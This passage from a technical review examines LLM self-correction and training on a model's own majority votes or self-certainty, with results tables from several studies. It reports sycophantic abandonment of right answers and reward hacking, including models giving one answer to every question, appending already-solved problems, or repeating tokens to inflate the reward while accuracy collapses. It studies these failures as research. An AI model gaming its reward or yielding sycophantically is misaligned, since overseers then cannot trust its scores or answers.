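A model that must reply in a few words has little chance to find an error. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) varied the limit on reply length for Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo-2 7B. Each model answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU or the science test ARC-Challenge, then received the same challenge that Sharma's team had used and replied within the limit. Lee then read the model's final answer from the probabilities of the four options.

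| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 |
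| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 |

Longer replies greatly increased repairs and had much less effect on damage. All three gains in the table are statistically significant. The loss for OLMo-2 is not, but it fits the formula, because the model's initial accuracy of 76.6% was above its break-even point of 74.2%.

A model can also apologize without changing its answer. On MMLU, OLMo-2 opened 80% of its longer replies with a concession but changed only 19.7% of its right answers to wrong ones. A test that counts apologies would greatly overstate how often the model gives up a right answer.

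Lee also found signs that abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones are different processes when the model has room to reason. A classifier was trained on the model's internal activations to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. When replies were short, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, so a single tendency to change answers may have been behind both. When the model was allowed 1,024 tokens, the classifier added nothing to the prediction of which right answers it would abandon.

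However, the models gave their first answers without any reasoning, so the long reply was their first chance to work through the question. The study did not test what happens when they reason before first answering, so some or all of the gain may have come from the reasoning rather than the challenge. Huang and colleagues had noticed a related problem in a writing task, where the request to revise contained instructions missing from the original prompt. Once they put those instructions in the original prompt, revision lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1. Reasoning also did not eliminate sycophantic self-correction. With long replies, Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

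### Tasks that reward a second look

A model can make its answers worse by re-checking them, even without pressure from a user. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked five models without built-in reasoning to find problems in their answers to college-level materials science questions and then revise them. The revisions made 342 right answers wrong and corrected 233 wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. About two-thirds of the initial answers were right, so the models changed roughly 10% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected 14% of their wrong ones. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticized a correct solution for a problem that did not exist. Asking a model to find problems implies that there are some, so in these cases the models may have been reacting to implied doubt as well as judging poorly.

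Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions but only 1.1 on hard ones, where there were fewer right answers to lose. Reasoning models, which re-check their work within a response, also seem to misdirect this effort. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that they reflect more on easier problems, and that their first answer largely determines whether the final one is right.

Results are much better when a model can check an answer against explicit conditions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on six benchmarks. One was SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Finding such an assignment is hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from two difficult benchmarks, BIG-Bench Extra Hard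 (BBEH) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The repair and damage rates are calculated from the shares of answers that changed.

| Model and test | Initial accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
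| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | +6.5 |

The SAT results are strong evidence that models can find and fix real errors, but the HLE result is not, even though accuracy rose significantly. DeepSeek changed most of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose only because it started with so few right answers, many of which were probably lucky guesses.

Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate the 23 kinds of task in BBEH by how easy it is to verify an answer. The average gain from re-checking was higher on tasks rated easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65) and on tasks that needed more reasoning (correlation 0.54). Results ranged from a gain of 16.2 points on logic puzzles to a loss of 4.3 points on movie recommendations, which scored low on both measures. But re-checking used two or three calls per question while the baseline used one, and they did not test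 a majority vote with the same number of calls. For SAT, a short program could check every sampled assignment without error.

Careful checking cannot supply a fact the model doesn't know. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested a procedure in which models wrote questions about their own claims, answered them independently and then revised. The error rate on the energy needed to form a compound was 29.5% with this procedure and 31.3% without it.

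### Evidence of error detection

The clearest evidence that models detect some of their errors comes from factual questions, where there is no reasoning to re-check. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to answer 7,227 trivia questions, judge whether each answer was correct, and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Random sampling cannot explain the improvement, because the model always gave its most probable answer.

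Gemma rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. When it replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. With that success rate and initial accuracy, re-checking raises the score if the model changes wrong answers more than about nine times as often as right ones, and Gemma rejected them 16 times as often. It still approved 68% of its wrong answers. The ownership effect, by which models have more confidence in answers presented as their own, makes them less likely to reject those answers, whether right or wrong.

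Kumaran and colleagues then examined Gemma's activations at the line break after its answer. Gemma processes text in order, so these activations cannot reflect a later request to check the answer. They still predicted which errors Gemma would reject, and did so better than its stated confidence and token probabilities. When the researchers corrupted Gemma's representation of the answer, error detection almost disappeared, and restoring only the activations at the line break recovered about 74% of it. Gemma had therefore begun to evaluate its answer before it was asked to check. The activations also predicted whether a replacement answer would be right, but only weakly (AUROC 0.61).

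### Prompts that reduce giving way

The wording of a re-check prompt affects how often a model changes its answer, but a prompt that discourages it from abandoning right answers can also keep it from correcting wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested five wordings on 11 models, using the same initial answers to yes-or-no questions about short passages. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording, which asked the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it, lowered accuracy the least. Wordings that urged the model to switch increased the number of right answers made wrong more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

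A stricter prompt told the model to keep its answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. Of OLMo-3-7B's 1,319 initial answers on GSM8K, 533 were right. With this prompt, the model kept all of those but corrected none of the other 786. Asking for a reason does not always protect right answers, either. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, the share of right answers it abandoned in short replies fell only from 7.9% to 7.3%. Changing the model's activations directly was more effective, but at one setting it prevented nearly all corrections as well as the loss of right answers.

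The best wording for a re-check prompt may also depend on the task. Huang and colleagues asked Llama-2 either to report any serious problems with its answer or to verify the answer and explain. After one re-check, the second wording gave higher accuracy on GSM8K (58.0% against 43.5%) but lower accuracy on CommonSenseQA (24.0% against 37.5%). Both wordings gave lower accuracy than not re-checking.

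Another approach is to have the model review its answer in a fresh conversation, where it sees neither the user's objections nor its earlier defense of the answer. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were planted ones, was 28.6% for a review in a fresh session, 27.1% for one review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review there. Only the fresh session's advantage over the second review was statistically significant, so a fresh context seems better than asking again in the same conversation but not clearly better than asking once. It also requires an extra session, and the reviewer loses any useful information in the conversation. No user pushed back in the experiment, so it does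 not show how much a fresh context reduces sycophancy.

A separate critic can be cheaper than self-checking for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that a critic cost less on two benchmarks than the best method in which the agent checked its own work. It also improved accuracy more, by 9.5 points compared with 6.0 on one benchmark and by 6.6 compared with 6.2 on the other. If the critic is a different model, though, the agent no longer relies on self-assessment alone.

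Developers can also re-check only some answers. Zhang trained classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to re-check it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, re-checking every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective re-checking raised it to 86.0%. On a test of causal reasoning, however, the classifier for Qwen3-Coder-30B left accuracy at 56.1%, while re-checking every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Training the classifiers requires questions with known answers. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because it is unclear from the records whether the training and test questions were always separate.

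## Training a model against its own majority vote

A majority vote can serve as a training reward as well as a selector. Yuxin Zuo and colleagues used it as a reward in 2025 in test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without their correct answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop. The model samples several responses to a question, and a parser finds the most common final answer. Each response earns a reward of one if it gives that answer and zero otherwise. An update then makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the next round starts from the updated model.

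The update subtracts the average reward for a question from the reward of each response to it. If five of eight responses agree, the average reward is 0.625, so each of the five counts as +0.375 and each of the other three as −0.625. If all eight agree, every result is zero and the question has no effect on the update.

When the majority answer is right, these rewards are the same as those an answer key would give. Even when it is wrong, some of the rewards are correct. Suppose three of eight responses share a wrong answer, two are correct, and three give other wrong answers. The first five get the wrong reward, but the last three correctly get none.

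The policy produces both the responses and the votes used to score them, so it can raise its reward either by answering more questions correctly or by making its answers agree more often, whether or not they are right.

### Sharpening toward the first majority

He and colleagues analyze an idealized update that reaches the best balance between the reward and a penalty, with weight β, on distance from the previous policy. As in the ideal trained policy described earlier, the update reweights each response by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Only responses with the majority answer have a reward of one, so the total probability p of that answer becomes

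p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and a starting probability of 0.55 for the majority answer, successive updates raise that probability to about 0.77, 0.90 and 0.96.

If the majority answer is right, accuracy on the question rises from 55% to 96% in three updates. If it is wrong and there are only two possible answers, accuracy falls from 45% to 23%, then 10%, then 4%. The average reward equals p, the share of responses that give the majority answer, in both cases, so a developer watching the reward cannot tell the two cases apart.

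In the earlier sycophancy example, preference training left 55% of samples agreeing with a user's false belief. Training the model on its majority vote would push that share toward 100%, so the model would almost always agree with the user even without voting. If the share had been 45%, training on votes over enough samples would have pushed it toward zero.

He et al. prove that p, the probability of the majority answer, converges to one. In the limit, responses with the majority answer keep their relative probabilities and all others fall to zero, just as with a very large vote from the original policy. In the ideal case, one sample from the trained model therefore gives the same result as a large vote, but training cannot correct the answer to a question that the original vote got wrong.

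The proof depends on three assumptions:

- **The majority answer never changes.** In a test on four math problems with 1,024 samples per vote, it never did, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to about 99% over 50 updates. Ordinary training uses far smaller votes. If two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, a vote of eight with random tie-breaking picks the less likely one 39% of the time, so luck in the first few rounds can decide which answer takes over.
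- **Every update makes real progress.** The theorem as stated requires only that p keeps rising, which is not enough, since p could rise forever without passing 0.8. The proof supplies the missing condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal policy.
- **The penalty applies to distance from the latest policy.** If it applied to distance from the original policy, p would stop at 0.77 in the example for as long as the vote returned the same answer.

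In practice the penalty is usually too weak to stop sharpening. He et al. used no penalty in most of their runs, and adding one with a weight of 0.005 delayed the eventual fall in accuracy by only about 40 updates.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 math problems. One run rewarded answers that matched the majority vote of eight samples, and another rewarded answers that matched the true answer. Early in training, the model trained on votes did as well as or better than the one trained on true answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Unlike voting with a fixed policy, training on the vote creates a score that can rise as quality drops, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization.

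They then varied the sampling temperature, the penalty, the number of samples and the number of policy updates between rounds of sampling. The collapse came sooner with larger votes, within 180 updates with 32 samples per question and within 220 with 16. Runs with eight or fewer samples lasted a full pass through the data, about 270 updates. More samples make a vote from a fixed policy more reliable, but here they also strengthened the push toward whichever answer was ahead. Even with the most stable combination of settings, accuracy collapsed after around 1,000 updates. Voting was still one of the two intrinsic rewards that degraded most slowly, out of the five they compared.

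The starting model made a large difference. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 updates, while more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on true answers. He et al. therefore propose training a model on its own votes until it collapses to judge whether it is worth training with labels. This test took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on true answers.

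Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found a similar rise and fall with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and majority votes over 32 responses. On two of three training sets, training on the vote reached the same peak accuracy as training on true answers. On all three, it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on held-out competition problems at its peak. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training on true answers continued to improve the model. The vote reward and the distance from the original policy both jumped at the time of the collapse.

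They recommend stopping training when accuracy peaks, which a developer can detect with a small set of labeled problems. This preserves the gains, but it means the method still needs some correct answers.

### One answer for every question

Shafayat and colleagues found that, after the collapse, the model wrote essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This maximizes the vote reward, which only compares answers to the same question and so doesn't penalize giving different questions the same answer.

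This can happen even when the reasoning remains sound. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions using majority votes over 16 responses. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates. They print two responses from later in the run. One correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and the other correctly derives a formula for a wheel's top speed. Both then give 0 as the final answer, and both received the full reward because all the other responses to the same question also gave 0.

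The vote depends only on the final answer. This is an advantage with a fixed policy, but during training it allows a model to write correct working and then give a different answer. A reader of either response would notice the contradiction immediately, but it has no effect on the vote reward.

Of the models that Rahman and colleagues first tested, only one, which specialized in mathematics, improved without collapsing. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters did not improve from training on its own majority vote. The base version of that model did better after they first trained it on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and then on worked examples of reasoning. The extra text did not help when the examples contained only the finished solutions. A model apparently needs to reason soundly before training on its own votes can improve it.

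The sharpening theorem treats each question separately, so the model should settle on its initial majority answer to each one, and accuracy should level off near that of the original vote. The theorem therefore does not predict that a model will answer 0 to everything, which can happen only if training on some questions changes the answers to others.

### Why wrong votes can still teach

Training on some questions can also improve the majority answers to others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that test-time reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. The vote could not have improved if training had only made the model more likely to give its initial majority answer to each question. In the paper's own experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of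 the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 updates on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as expected from drawing new samples alone.

Their explanation is that each update adds up the gradients from a whole batch of questions, where a question's gradient is the direction in which it would change the model's parameters. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote on one question therefore hardly affects the model's output on it, and wrong votes matter only if those on many questions push the parameters in the same direction.

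If the errors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel. Going from one question to 256 multiplies the size of their sum by only 16, the square root of 256, while the part of the gradient that correct labels share grows 256-fold. A large batch can therefore move the model in nearly the right direction even if many of its votes are wrong.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues took one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and calculated the update that each of several rewards would produce. They compared each update with the update from using the true answers by measuring the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because they are corrected for sampling noise.

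| Reward | Responses judged wrongly | Cosine with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers with random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Learned reward model | no fixed rate | 0.982 |
| Response length alone | no fixed rate | −0.415 |

The second and third rows have the same error rate, but the random errors in one cancel out, while the errors in the other consistently penalize long correct responses and reward short wrong ones. The reward model's errors are also consistent, because it favors the same kinds of response on every question. Its update was about 11 degrees off, while the majority vote's update was indistinguishable from the correct direction. This is direct evidence that a majority vote can be a more accurate training signal than a reward model, although the comparison covers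 only one small model, before any training, and one general-purpose reward model.

By the same reasoning, voting should fail when a model makes the same kind of mistake on many questions. Wilson and colleagues give widely held misconceptions as an example. Sycophancy is probably another, since the same tendency to agree with the user affects answers to many prompts. However, their training questions contained no user opinions.

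Although each update was in nearly the correct direction, training on votes did not match training on true answers. After 20 updates, training on votes had raised single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points from true answers. But the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on true answers. Most of the benefit of training on votes was therefore sharpening, in which the model learned to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting.

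The errors from different updates were also slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. Over the nine updates Wilson and colleagues measured, the errors built up somewhat faster than unrelated errors would. Their runs ended long before the collapses in the other experiments, so the results do not show whether this small shared component eventually causes a collapse.

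### Why collapse depends on the number of problems

He and colleagues found that small training sets prevented collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 updates each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward rose while accuracy fell. In three repetitions of the experiment, none of the runs with 32 problems collapsed and all of those with 512 did. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest, so repeating problems cannot explain the collapse.

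Training on 32 problems was stable even when nearly all the votes were wrong. The test used problems on which a wrong answer had won the vote with more than 40% of 64 samples. After 100 updates, none of the votes matched the true answer, yet accuracy on two sets of competition problems improved. The wrong votes may not have taught the model any mathematics, because, as Wilson and colleagues note, Qwen models can improve even from rewards unrelated to correctness.

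The result suggests that the vote reward is safer when used to train on a small test set just before answering it. When He and colleagues did this with 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and stayed up, both on those problems and on a separate competition. They suspect that a small set causes only local overfitting. After 600 updates, the policy's KL divergence from the original was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This difference does not explain why the policy should converge on one answer to hundreds of problems.

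Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a simplified model with N problems and two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of answering plus on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is a preference for plus that all the problems share, and λ is the strength of the shared preference. In a language model, v might represent a general liking for short answers or for a particular number. If p is the probability of plus, a vote of three changes the log-odds on average in proportion to

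F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This push is zero when the answers are equally likely, favors whichever answer is ahead, and fades as the model becomes certain.

Each problem's own term receives only 1/N of the training, while every problem trains the shared preference. If the model leans toward one answer on half the problems and toward the other answer on the rest, their effects on the shared preference cancel at first. But sampling noise soon creates a small imbalance, which grows as long as the leading answer on most problems has a probability below about 79%. With more problems, each one takes longer to pass that threshold, so the imbalance has more time to grow. If it grows large enough, it reverses the leading answer on the problems that leaned the other way, and the model gives the same answer to every problem.

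Collapse should therefore occur when N exceeds a critical number of about

2.6 / (λ²·ln(F*/F₀)),

where F₀ is the push toward the leading answer at the start of training and F* is its value at the 79% boundary, about 0.096. Ding estimated the constant 2.6 from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and a leading answer that starts at 62%, the formula gives about 510 problems, and the simulated threshold was 536. If the leading answer starts at 75%, the threshold rises to about 10,000, and above 79% the simplified model never collapses. This fits the observation that base models, which tend to be less certain, collapse sooner than models with further training. The similarity to the threshold that He and colleagues found is not evidence for the theory, because λ was set by hand.

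Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to compare sums of digits using its own votes. No run collapsed when the network was built so that no change could push all its answers the same way. Adding a shared preference back caused collapse, and a stronger preference caused it more often. The theory was much less successful at predicting individual cases. Predictions based on the network before training were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. The theory has not had a comparable test in a language model.

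Ding also tried a remedy, a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. It stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network's answers were balanced and confident but followed a pattern unrelated to the task.

The two October 2026 explanations are compatible on the main point, since errors that cancel within a batch may still share a small component that grows over hundreds of updates. They differ on which problems to train on. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems because they expect errors to accumulate when a model repeats problems. But the model trained on the same 32 problems 600 times was stable, while those given a steady supply of new problems collapsed. No experiment has yet varied the number of problems and the number of repetitions independently.

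### Voting across rephrased questions

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) aims to make agreement harder to fake by pairing each question with a rephrased version. A response to the original earns a reward if it matches the majority answer to the rephrased question, and vice versa. An answer that depends on a quirk of wording therefore tends to lose its reward. But if the rephrasing accidentally changes the problem, the vote can penalize correct responses.

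A second version takes the votes from a teacher, a slowly updated average of the policy's earlier parameters, so that the policy cannot immediately change its own training signal. A third version combines the teacher with rephrasing. The table shows percent accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on the MATH problems.

| Training reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
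| None (original model) | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Plain majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Vote on rephrased questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Vote by slow teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

All three versions beat the plain vote on the first three tests. They did slightly worse on AIME 2024, but that test has only 30 problems, and the largest difference is less than one problem. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.31% across models and tests over other rewards that need no labels. Their training curves did not show the usual collapse.

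The large gains on GSM8K are probably weak evidence of better reasoning. The original model solved 72% of the harder MATH-500 problems but only 28% of GSM8K's grade-school problems, probably because it gave many answers in a form that the parser could not read. Any reward that taught it the right format would have raised the score. The gains over the plain-vote reward are more informative, because that reward also teaches the format.

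A teacher that lags too far behind the current policy could also slow learning. When Wilson and colleagues took votes from a frozen copy of the starting model, the labels were almost as accurate as those from the current policy, but the resulting update captured much less of the true-answer update.

None of the three versions removes the incentive to give the same answer to every question, although they make that strategy harder to reach. A model that always answers 0 also answers 0 to the rephrased question, and a teacher that follows the policy will eventually vote for 0 too, so the model still gets a perfect reward. Rephrasing would also do little against sycophancy if the new wording kept the user's false belief, because the model could agree with the user under both wordings.

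## Training a model against its own token-level confidence

Token-level confidence, unlike a majority vote, can serve as a training reward for any kind of text. The formulas are the same as those used to select responses, but training can change the text in ways that raise the score.

### Self-certainty as the only reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards a model only for self-certainty. The policy writes several responses to each problem, and response i with self-certainty uᵢ gets the advantage

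Aᵢ = (uᵢ − mean(u)) / std(u),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the responses to that problem. Updates then favor responses with positive advantages, as in training on votes. Apart from the reward, this is GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that usually scores responses against correct answers.

The researchers trained small Qwen models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, generating seven responses to each. The table shows percent accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B. The last two columns are programming tests, although the model was trained only on math.

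| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training on self-certainty gave slightly worse results than training on true answers in math and much better results in programming. The LiveCodeBench gain depended on the penalty for distance from the original policy. It appeared with a penalty weight of 0.005 or 0.01, but with a weight of 0.0001 or zero, accuracy was no higher than the original model's. With 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the two methods' LiveCodeBench scores were within one point of each other.

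Some of the improvement came from learning to respond properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. Afterward it scored 71.1%, though it probably had much of that ability before training. The reward still mattered, because Qwen2.5-3B became much worse when Zhao and colleagues assigned rewards at random.

Self-certainty may also be useful as preparation for training with labels. A model trained for one pass through the problems with self-certainty and then one with true answers scored 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with true answers. Averaging the advantages computed from the two signals gave 63.2%, no better than using true answers alone.

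### Frozen scores and direct maximization

In Intuitor, the current policy computes the self-certainty of its own responses, so the scorer changes with every update. Zhao and colleagues compared this with scoring by a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates against the frozen copy, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the average self-certainty, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The result contradicts Kang and colleagues' conclusion about padding.

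Training stayed stable for the whole run when the current policy was the scorer, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scorer prevents exploitation. Their results with larger models cast doubt on this conclusion. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the problem it was given and then start on an unrelated one. Under the original settings, this tendency grew stronger and the model's behavior collapsed, even though the scorer was being updated. Training became stable after they simplified the system prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled sixteen responses per problem.

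Training a model to maximize self-certainty directly, by following its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, raised accuracy at first, but accuracy then collapsed. It may have collapsed because self-certainty averages −log p over the whole vocabulary, and −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. If a model lowers the probability of half the vocabulary from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹², its self-certainty rises by about 4.6, yet its responses hardly change because it almost never wrote those tokens. Intuitor instead treats the self-certainty scores as fixed numbers during each update and changes only how likely the sampled responses are.

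Dividing by the standard deviation also limits the size of each advantage. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, prove that with G responses no advantage can exceed (G − 1)/√G, which is about 2.3 for seven responses. They also show that this limit does not prevent collapse. In their example, the first token of a response commits the model to one of three routes:

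| Route | Initial probability | Answer | Certainty of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | Wrong | Lowest |
| Second | 19% | Right | Middle |
| Third | 1% | Wrong | Highest |

Training on self-certainty initially moves probability mostly from the first route to the second, so the share of right answers rises from 19% to about 52%. The third route then becomes dominant, and the share of right answers falls toward zero while self-certainty keeps rising. The example has no penalty on distance from the original policy, but it shows that early gains can be followed by failure even when the reward formula stays the same.

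### Early gains and later decline

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared self-certainty with two other rewards, average log-probability and negative entropy, over 80 updates. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500 for some of the runs.

| Model | Reward | Start | 20 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Negative entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | Collapsed |
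| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Negative entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Negative entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Negative entropy | 63.6 | 61.9 | Collapsed |

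They summarize the pattern as improvement until about update 20, then a decline to below the starting model's performance. That summary fits the self-certainty runs on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, but not every run. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, kept improving. Both Qwen3 models kept most of the gains they made when trained on negative entropy.

For Qwen2.5-3B, the early gain came entirely from formatting. The original model reached the right answer on 291 problems but put only 260 of those answers in the required format. After 20 updates, it had 289 right answers, 288 of them in the required format. After 40 updates, it had only 261 right answers, so its reasoning had become worse.

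The large gains for the Qwen3 models may have a similar explanation. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, and in the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer but kept re-checking it until it reached the limit. After 40 updates on negative entropy, it finished within the limit. But in an example from update 80, it made an arithmetic mistake in a short solution and didn't check its work.

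Zhang and colleagues link both changes to words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", which tend to appear where the model is unsure how to continue. Rewarding confidence makes these words rarer, which at first reduces excessive doubt but later makes the model settle on an answer too soon. With self-certainty as the reward, their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 5.4% to 3.4%. In Qwen3-4B's responses, it levelled off at about 4.4% after 20 to 40 updates, but accuracy still ended well below its level at update 20, so word frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

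### The role of initial entropy

The instruction-tuned model in the table lost accuracy from the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its low initial entropy, meaning it was already fairly sure of each next token. To test this, they averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions and trained each mixture on self-certainty. The base model had an entropy of 0.81 and the instruction-tuned one 0.38. Mixtures with an entropy of 0.49 or more improved clearly, while a mixture at 0.44 improved little or not at all.

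Mixing also changes how well a model follows instructions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of entropy from the effect of removing formatting errors. Entropy is a poor guide to how long training stays useful, because high entropy leaves more room for sharpening whether or not the favored answers are right. In the voting runs by He and colleagues, the base models that collapsed early had started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts.

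Instruction tuning may not always rule out gains, either. Zhang and colleagues list Qwen3-1.7B as a base model, but He and colleagues use that name for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. If both groups used the same model, then an instruction-tuned model gained 13 points from 20 updates on negative entropy, probably because its responses had exceeded the length limit before training.

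### Five rewards and their failures

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. Accuracy eventually fell, or was likely to fall, under every reward, but the responses changed in different ways depending on the reward.

| Reward | Easiest way to raise it without better reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | Write fewer tokens | Very short answers |
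| Average log-probability | Add predictable tokens | Repetition |
| Negative entropy | Add predictable tokens | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Add tokens with high self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | Give the same final answer every time | Slow decline |

The first reward is the exponential of the total log-probability, so it has the same strong bias toward short responses. A model therefore raises its reward far more by cutting out reasoning than by improving it.

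The next two rewards average over tokens, so predictable or repeated text raises them, as it does in selection by likelihood. A selector can return repetitive text only if the fixed policy writes it, but training makes the policy write it often. Zhao and colleagues saw the same failures in other models. Rewarding total log-probability made Qwen2.5-3B's responses collapse in length, while rewarding the average made Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses too long. Rewarding negative entropy made Qwen2.5-1.5B repeat a single character, whatever the prompt.

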